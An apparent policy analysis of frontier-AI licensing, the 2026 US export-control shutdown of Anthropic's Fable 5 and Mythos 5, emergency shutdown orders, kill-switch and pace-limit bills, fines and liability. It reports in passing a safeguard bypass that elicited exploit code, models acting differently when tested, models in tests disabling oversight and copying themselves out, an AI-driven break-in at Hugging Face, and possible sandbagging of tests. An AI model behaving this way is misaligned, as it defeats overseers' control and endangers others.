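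The default when a regulator doesn't respond can vary with the risk. The FDA still lets clinical trials begin 30 days after the application unless it stops them, because a trial exposes a limited number of people under supervision. A similar division would make sense for AI. A developer could proceed without a response for a minor update, or for a small release on its own servers that it can reverse. A model with much stronger dangerous abilities, or any publication of its weights, should wait for explicit approval. If the regulator delayed, the developer could ask a court to order it to decide, though not to approve.

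### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Supporters of licensing often cite the FDA, and Anderljung et al. and Salvador both used medicines as a precedent. AI models resemble drugs in some respects. The company knows far more about the product than its buyers do, it profits from an early launch, and harm may not show up until many people have used the product. Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company and makes it pay for the experiments.

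The comparison with drug approval starts to fail at the experiments. A drug trial works because its participants resemble the patients who will take the drug later, so researchers can estimate how often a side effect will occur. The main danger from a frontier model may come from a few skilled people who are trying to defeat its safeguards and who learn from one another's attempts. Testing the model with ordinary users, however many, can't show how often those people will succeed. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

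Unlike a drug, an AI model keeps changing after approval, and customers connect it to new tools. Most of a drug's risks also fall on the patient, who may accept them for the sake of a cure. The FDA can therefore weigh benefits and harms to roughly the same group, which an AI regulator usually can't do.

Aviation is a closer comparison in one way, because regulators certify aircraft that could kill bystanders as well as passengers. They also approve manufacturers and later modifications. But they can draw on evidence from decades of crashes and a good understanding of why wings break, and nobody has comparable knowledge of why a model behaves as it does.

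### The arguments against licensing

Critics say licensing protects companies that are already large, because they can afford the lawyers and will help write the tests. How much the fees matter depends on the threshold. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million, so a $5 million application adds less than 4%. At the European threshold of 10^25, the run costs about $14 million and the same application adds more than a third. A high threshold therefore removes much of the objection about fees, but a six-month wait would still hurt a new company with a single product and a year's money in the bank more than it would hurt Google.

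Delay can itself lead to deaths, for instance if the model would have helped repair a hospital's software before criminals attacked it. Supporters reply that deadlines, fees and limited early release can shorten the wait, which is true up to a point. The same ability can often be used for defence and attack, so the regulator could give security teams a hacking model first while it continued to review the general release.

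Auditors already lack an agreed measure of safety, and without one a regulator would have to guess in the hardest cases. But without licensing, the developer would make that guess, and it benefits from deciding that the model is safe. A regulator can also refuse a licence for simpler reasons, such as skipped tests or poor security. The lack of a measure is a stronger objection to approval before training, when there is no model to examine, than to approval before release.

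Political misuse is perhaps the most worrying problem. An official who can refuse a licence can demand favours for granting one. A government might hold up a model because its developer had refused a military contract, or because the model's answers embarrassed the president. China's regulator openly uses its approvals to control political speech. An American court would be unlikely to allow that, but an official might attempt it less openly. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will, so the new regulator in all three bills would be more exposed to political pressure than the independent body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023.

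The usual safeguards are published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises both strong oversight and "due process" in the SAFE AI Act. Appeals are of limited help because a judge will hesitate to overrule a technical finding based on secret tests, and a developer that wins after a year has lost most of the value of approval. Still, the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that the realistic alternative to a licence with written limits may be improvised pressure with fewer limits.

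Finally, developers might leave the country. A licence for release is hard to escape this way, because it applies to sales in the country wherever the company trained the model, and few developers would give up American customers to avoid an application. A licence for training is easier to avoid. A company could train in a rented data centre abroad and apply for a licence only when it wanted to sell at home, unless the law also covered foreign runs by domestic companies or other countries adopted similar rules. Neither licence does much about a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no business in the country. The regulator could forbid local companies to host the model or build it into their products, but people could still download it.

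## How the United States came to approve releases in 2026

Over the summer of 2026, the US government took much of the control over releases that a licensing law would have given it, although Congress had passed no such law. It used an executive order, a letter to one company, a request to another and procedures it has kept from the public.

### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House started work on a response. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to any model whose score on a classified hacking benchmark made it a "covered frontier model". The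 developer could also help officials choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The government would have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to the trusted partners, so the general public could wait longer.

The order says that nothing in its section on releases authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, and that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer that thought officials were running a licensing system anyway could not sue based on the order alone.

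At first the order looked weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, found no penalties for companies that stayed out, though they thought such companies might be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts.

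### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. The government had seen the model before release and helped test Fable's safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts of what followed. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the method was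 narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit over the government's secrecy, says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

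On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported the change that day in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

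On 30 June, Anthropic also published commitments to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and set aside computing power for government research. It described some of these as extensions of existing work and others as its own proposals, though a licensing regulator might have imposed much the same conditions.

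### How using a chatbot became an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. BIS can act much faster by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on particular exports. The requirement binds that company immediately, without public notice or comment. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that BIS had sent Nvidia such letters about sales of its products to China.

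The letter to Anthropic was not a permanent ban, since the company could have applied for licences. But it had no licence and an hour and a half to comply, so it had to cut off people's access.

The letter applied to people inside the United States under the rule on "deemed exports". If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens controlled design files at a factory in California, the law treats this as an export to Canada, even though the files never cross a border, because she could take the knowledge home. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. At Anthropic, it would have covered researchers on visas, and Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

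Ordinary Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Ohio is also a foreign national. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That could let the company obey a future letter without disconnecting everyone, though users would lose some privacy.

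### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

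The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. No public letter required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models. HSF Kramer, which advises companies and has less of a political stake, also concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part. Neither can show that OpenAI agreed out of fear. A company might also accept a short delay because it shares the government's concern or wants the government's business. But a request is harder to refuse when the official making it can cut off the company's customers the same evening.

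On 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials went over it with invited companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Unlike the benchmark, the framework is not classified, but an official said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

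Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the framework. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But in early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

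Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on model test results while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

### Does export law cover the use of a model?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be treating as the export. The three affect very different groups of people.

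| What counts as the export | Who loses access | Legal difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can reach the weights | Fairly small |
| Dangerous output, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who could obtain it | Depends on how well the safeguards work |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Large |

The weights are the easiest case for export control, because someone who has them has the technology itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some models' weights under export control, but no administration enforced it and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. A control on weights alone would not have affected the public's access to Fable 5, because the weights stay on the servers when someone types in a question.

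Model output is harder to classify. Export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. Working attack code might qualify, but a summary of a novel would not. To block all use on this basis, the government has to argue that the safeguards are too poor to separate the two kinds of output, a point on which it and Anthropic disagreed.

The broadest reading conflicts with the department's past advice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export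 controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about an existing power.

One of the two legal grounds the letter cited was the 2018 act's section on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. This section helps the government because it expressly allows interim controls imposed by informing a person that an export needs a licence. But it covers technologies that the government has identified through a process with public comment, and nobody outside the government has seen such a process for Fable 5.

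The other ground was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person. The concern also does not explain why people in countries such as Canada needed a licence.

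The Bureau of Industry and Security has since shown that it can work more openly. In November it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in overseas data centres. The rule took effect at once but gave the public 60 days to comment. It also avoids the legal problem with Fable 5, because it requires a licence to supply the chips to such data centres and does not treat each rental as an export.

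### Getting into court

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the letter. As a result, no court has decided whether the letter was lawful.

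A challenge would have been hard to win. People who dispute a federal agency's decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or inadequately explained. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from that kind of review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution, but it can't win merely by showing that they misread a test result. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security.

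The government can usually end such a case by lifting the control. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a Texas case about files for 3D-printed guns, officials asked the court to dismiss the claims because the department no longer regulated the files' export. Courts sometimes let such a case continue when the dispute is likely to recur. But the controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, and a lawsuit takes far longer than that without an emergency ruling.

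Free speech is one of the remaining constitutional grounds for a challenge. American courts considered export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A model's answers resemble speech even more than code does, and users could claim a right to receive them. But the court also recognised that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that the government has more room to regulate those functions. A control aimed at hacking ability would probably survive a challenge more easily than one aimed at a model's political opinions. The June letter was vulnerable because it cut off access to essays and recipes as well as attack code.

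Anthropic might also have claimed that the letter was retaliation. In August a judge ruled in a separate dispute that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly welcomed the export controls, which would have helped the claim. But pure retaliation would be hard to prove, because Amazon's report gave the government an independent reason to act, and the government lifted the controls soon after Anthropic addressed the report.

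### The security reasons

The government had a credible warning about a model that Anthropic itself considered dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can outperform all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with protections added. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that officials were concerned about misuse by military intelligence in China and Russia. An attacker who learns how to bypass the protections can do so the same day, months before the government could publish a rule. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the decision on the company's response to the warning. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have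 taken it.

The evidence that this particular bypass was dangerous is much weaker. Anthropic gave the same tasks to eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, a foreign spy could have got the same help without the bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials could still reasonably have feared that one bypass would lead to others, and they had little time to find out.

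Nationality was a strange basis for the control, however large the danger was. The bypass worked equally well for American and foreign criminals, and a foreign intelligence service can use a stolen American account. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the letter would still have left the bypass open to everyone in the country who met the nationality requirement.

### Who gets to see the rules

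The critics' complaints about secrecy and unequal treatment overlap, because some companies know the rules and others don't. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A small company can't prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen. It also can't find out which of its competitors the government chose as trusted partners, or why it was passed over.

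The reasons for keeping the benchmark's tasks secret don't apply to the rest of the framework. Protect Democracy is asking only for the procedures, the terms and the names of the participants, not for the benchmark or the threshold.

Unequal treatment is hard to prove. Rozenshtein noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking skills. Anthropic got a letter with legal force, while OpenAI got a request and a staged launch. But the two cases differed somewhat, because OpenAI had not yet released its model and did what the government asked. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives one political party early access before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it without published rules or a list of partners.

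Foreign customers have even less information. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the episode showed America's allies they could lose a frontier model overnight. It predicts that this will push them towards their own models or Chinese open-weight ones. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, still counted this among the open questions in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

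### Compared with a statutory licence

A licensing law would have changed what the companies behind GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 knew beforehand and how they could respond to a refusal, but it might not have kept either model on the market in June.

| | Practice in 2026 | A well-drafted licensing law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | Secret threshold and unpublished framework | Standards in the law or in public regulations |
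| Deadlines | Up to 30 days of government access, with no public rule on what follows | A time limit, and a rule for when the regulator misses it |
| Reasons | No specific details in the letter to Anthropic | A written explanation of any refusal |
| Appeal | No rights under the order, and little review under export law | A right to go to a tribunal or court |

Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has already proposed draft criteria that score each bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are sound. A regulator could adopt this scale but set the score that triggers a shutdown itself, since companies that sell models shouldn't have the final say on it.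 Alternatively, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category of its control list, which would let every developer know whether its models are affected.

The informal system was fairly quick. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval. A licensing office with a queue would probably have taken longer, since few formal regulators decide that quickly. But no developer can count on the same treatment next time. The order's 30-day limit applies only to the government's early access, and no provision states that the developer may go ahead on day 31.

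Written reasons would have helped the government as well as Anthropic. The company says it received only verbal evidence of the bypass and had to work out which report had prompted the letter. A two-page description of the problem, with the secret parts removed, might have led to a fix sooner.

Export regulations let a company appeal some BIS decisions to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic himself, so the Under Secretary would have been reviewing a superior's decision. A licensing law could send appeals to a judge with clearance to see the classified evidence. RUSI compares this with the European Union, where the AI Office has published legal powers to demand information about a model and to evaluate it. Those powers don't include approving releases, but developers can at least read them.

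Congress would also need to decide how export controls apply to a model that already has a licence. Unless the law prevented it, Commerce could send an is-informed letter a week after the new regulator approved a model following a full review, leaving the developer in the same position as Anthropic despite its licence. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on a model, whichever power the government uses. An emergency exception would still make sense for dangers that appear after approval, if it expires within weeks unless a judge extends it.

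## Orders to stop, fines and liability

A regulator can order a developer to stop running a dangerous model or fine it for breaking a rule, and people whom the model has harmed may be able to sue. An order works fastest but gives one official a great deal of power. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act limits that power by setting expiry dates and allowing court challenges. When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, the cutoff had no expiry date and the company had little chance of winning a lawsuit.

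### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The Commerce Secretary would have to find that a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan defines this as a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A referral from a verification organisation may start the process, but the Secretary can also act without one.

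1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, notifies the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can go straight to an order.
2. A provisional order suspends or restricts the model's development, deployment or internal use. It expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 90 days.
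4. The Secretary can renew the final order only by making a fresh finding.

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March and replaces it with a final one when it expires on 15 April. The final order runs until 14 July, so the developer could lose 135 days of sales before the Secretary has to consider renewal.

The developer can object much sooner by asking for an expedited administrative hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. After that it can go to the federal district court in Washington, the only trial court with power to review the order, and then to the appeals court there. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. Congress receives a copy of every order.

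Because the Secretary has the burden of proof, inconclusive evidence helps the developer, unlike under a licensing law.

The threshold also leaves out a lot of bad behaviour. A model that kept hacking small firms might never threaten $1 billion of damage in one incident. The Secretary could argue that such a model will eventually break into a hospital's systems, but a judge may not accept that this threat is imminent.

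This order would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export control letter for that purpose, though it might still send one on other grounds, such as use by a foreign military.

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A judge is harder for the White House to pressure than a cabinet secretary, and courts can issue emergency orders within a day. But officials would need evidence that would satisfy a court before they could stop anything, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets them act on a preliminary determination and defend it afterwards. Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the text, according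 to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### The kill switch bill and AB 1

An order is useless if the developer can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the Homeland Security Secretary would choose a response to match the severity of the incident after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. This flexibility is useful because hospitals and banks may depend on the model. For instance, officials could make the developer disconnect its agents from the internet but leave ordinary chat running.

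A working switch also has to stop a model that interferes with its own shutdown. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which backs the bill, says models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Developers would therefore need a control that the model can't reach, and would need to practise using it.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. If Congress passed both bills as they stood in July, it would have to reconcile the Homeland Security Secretary's power with the FRONTIER Act's provision that it is the only federal route.

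AB 1's emergency powers would also let California officials stop a training run, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. If those powers cover the same loss-of-control incidents as the bill's reporting rules, officials could respond to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face without having to predict 50 deaths.

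| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | AI Kill Switch Act | California AB 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Office of Emergency Services |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Emergencies such as a critical safety incident |
| What it can require | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use | Slowing, suspending or shutting down a model | Containing an incident, disclosing information or halting training |

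In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the idea in September 2026 amid alarm over the break-ins. State senators have since proposed emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026).

### What an order can stop

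If a model runs only on servers that the developer owns or rents, the developer can easily end service by refusing requests and shutting down the programs that run the model. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

Halting a training run is also easy. Developers save the weights at intervals, so a developer that stops loses only the work since the last save and can resume later. But the saved weights are a working model, perhaps already a dangerous one. If an order halted training without restricting the use of those weights, the developer could still run them.

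Internal use is harder to police, because there are no customers to notice if it continues. The regulator would need either access to the company's records or someone inside the building. It would probably also want to exempt the staff investigating the problem, since they may have to run the model.

No order to a developer can recall weights that someone else has copied. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it takes a little over two hours:

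8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

Someone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can run it on their own hardware without contacting the developer, so shutting down the developer's servers does not stop it. A developer could release the model with software that checks for permission before each use, but anyone with the weights can run them with different software. Police can seize the copies they find in their own country and ask other governments to do the same. In line with this limit, SB 1047 required a shutdown ability only for copies under the developer's control.

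The regulator also has to know whom to order to stop. OpenAI could have ended the Hugging Face break-in by shutting down its models, but it only traced the attack to them four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

### Limits on the pace of development

Some bills would limit how quickly developers can build stronger models, even if no model has proved dangerous. The draft SAFE AI Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 2 December, would let CAISI set such limits.

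California's SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more specific. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would apply from 1 April 2027 to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year.

The first limit caps the share of a developer's computation that can go to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second bars the developer from using a model to automate its own frontier AI research for a set time after the model's weights last changed. During that time, the developer may still train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. If the wait were 90 days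 and a model's weights last changed on 1 May, the developer could use it to automate that research from 30 July.

From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of computation go to safety work. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

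Supporters mainly worry that AI will speed up AI research. If each model helps its developer build the next one sooner, people will have less time to test new models and find ways to control them. Unlike a voluntary pause, a legal limit would also slow a developer's main rivals. Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think SB 27 could gain about a year for safety research and wider agreements, though they call that quite optimistic. They have advised one of the bill's sponsors but also criticise the bill in detail.

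A cap on the share of computation used for research doesn't limit the total amount used for research. Suppose a developer uses 60,000 chips for research and 40,000 to serve customers, and the legislature caps research at 50%. The developer can comply by moving 10,000 chips from research to customers. It can also add 20,000 chips for customers, for a total of 120,000, which costs money but doesn't slow the research. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, likes other parts of SB 27 but worries about fractional caps.

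The share also depends on how the developer counts. The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose the method. Suppose a developer divides identical chips equally between research and customers, and the research chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed while the others run at 20%. Measured by capacity, research takes up half the computation. Measured by operations actually performed, it takes up two-thirds:

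40 ÷ (40 + 20) = 67%

The developer would presumably report the lower figure. Lifland and colleagues point out that a company with several types of chip has even more freedom to do this.

They are more concerned about an exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. A new model below that size can already beat larger models old enough to have passed a waiting period of several months, and a developer could use it for research immediately. Customers wouldn't have to wait either, so a start-up could use the latest large model for AI research and pass the results back to the model's developer.

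Large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computation, but the bill would not require independent checks of those reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit them.

The SAFE AI Act draft would allow limits on the growth of abilities. Such limits avoid these accounting problems but require a scale for ability. A model whose score on a hacking test rises from 90% to 95% has gained only five points but halved its failures, so the size of the improvement depends on the scale. A developer close to the limit would also have a reason to test its model without the best tools, to keep its score down.

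Even if the measurements are sound, pace limits delay useful models along with dangerous ones, and foreign developers outside California's jurisdiction could catch up. SB 27 would at least leave customers free to use new models, because it mainly restricts developers' internal use of them.

It may also come too late. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher all fall in 2027, one of them in May. Many people expect slower progress, but Bores, Gounardes and Didech, who wrote the US state laws, share the worry about timing. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, they ask developers to immediately agree on limits among themselves and let third parties verify them. Such an agreement among competitors might violate antitrust law, a problem that a statute could avoid.

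### Fines and the gain from breaking the rules

The US state laws fine large developers a fixed amount per violation, while the EU's AI Act ties the maximum fine to the company's size. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. Most of the bills would add daily fines.

| Law or bill | Fine |
| --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
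| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order |
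| California SB 27 | Up to $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, not yet set, per violation per day, whichever is higher |

The figure for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a minimum, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, so a court could not reduce it to a token sum. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would also impose civil penalties.

Suppose a developer can release a model 45 days early by skipping a required safety test, and would earn an extra $2 million a day, or $90 million in all. It puts the chance that officials will find out and prove the violation at 30%. A company that cares only about money compares its gain with the expected fine:

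expected fine = chance of detection × fine

With a single $1 million fine, the calculation is:

30% × $1 million = $300,000

With $10 million a day for 45 days, it is:

30% × $450 million = $135 million

The single fine would be tiny compared with $90 million even if detection were certain. With the daily fine, skipping the test would lose money on average.

Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the $10 million rate applies only to a developer that defies an emergency order. The government already knows about the model by then, so the expected fine is close to the full $450 million and the developer should obey. For skipping the test, the rate is at most $1 million a day:

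30% × $45 million = $13.5 million

The developer would still be $76.5 million better off. Evaluators inside the company might raise the chance of detection to 90%, but the expected fine would then be only $40.5 million. At a 30% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $300 million to remove the gain. The European maximum exceeds $300 million for companies with worldwide turnover above $10 billion.

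Real companies also worry about their reputations, and a regulator that discovers the violation may be able to stop sales as well. But courts often impose less than the maximum.

Daily fines have a similar weakness with the biggest companies. A developer that earned $15 million a day from a model could defy an emergency order, pay $10 million a day and still profit. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by making wilful violations a crime. SB 27 has no criminal penalties, so how well it deters the largest developers will depend on the percentage of revenue that legislators choose.

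### Liability for what a model does unprompted

A fine goes to the government, so a company whose systems a model has wrecked would have to sue for compensation. Most such suits would allege negligence. The victim would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and did not take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. The Senate draft that Stan described includes a duty of care which, depending on its wording, could settle whether a developer owes a duty to someone who has never used its products.

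Existing law is hard to apply when nobody told the model to attack. Hacking laws generally punish intentional break-ins, and a developer can reply that none of its staff intended one. The SAFE AI Act draft, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe it, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, so the victim would not need to find a person who meant any harm.

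The effect of liability would depend largely on whether victims still had to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, which American courts apply to activities such as blasting, a defendant pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. This would give AI developers a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. It might also make them reluctant to release useful agents, because good safeguards would be no defence. Under a negligence rule, victims would have to bear the loss themselves if the developer had been careful.

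California's legislators have avoided the question so far. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost liability provisions in bargaining before it became law. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may show how far older laws reach.

Even with a clear rule, the victim has to prove that a particular model caused the damage. An AI agent can work through rented servers and stolen passwords, so the victim may see only an anonymous intruder. OpenAI identified its own models and published an account. Another developer could stay silent and delete its records on schedule before anyone asked for them. The AI Kill Switch Act would help by requiring developers to preserve forensic records.

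Good records may show that several parties contributed to the harm. Perhaps the developer trained a reckless model, a customer gave it an administrator's password, and the victim had ignored a security update for six months. A court can divide the loss among them, but the argument will be long and expensive. If the model was open-weight and someone retrained it, the original developer will blame the retraining.

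The largest harms raise a problem that better evidence can't solve. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets runs a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. The expected harm is:

1% × $50 billion = $500 million a year

But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payment is:

1% × $5 billion = $50 million a year

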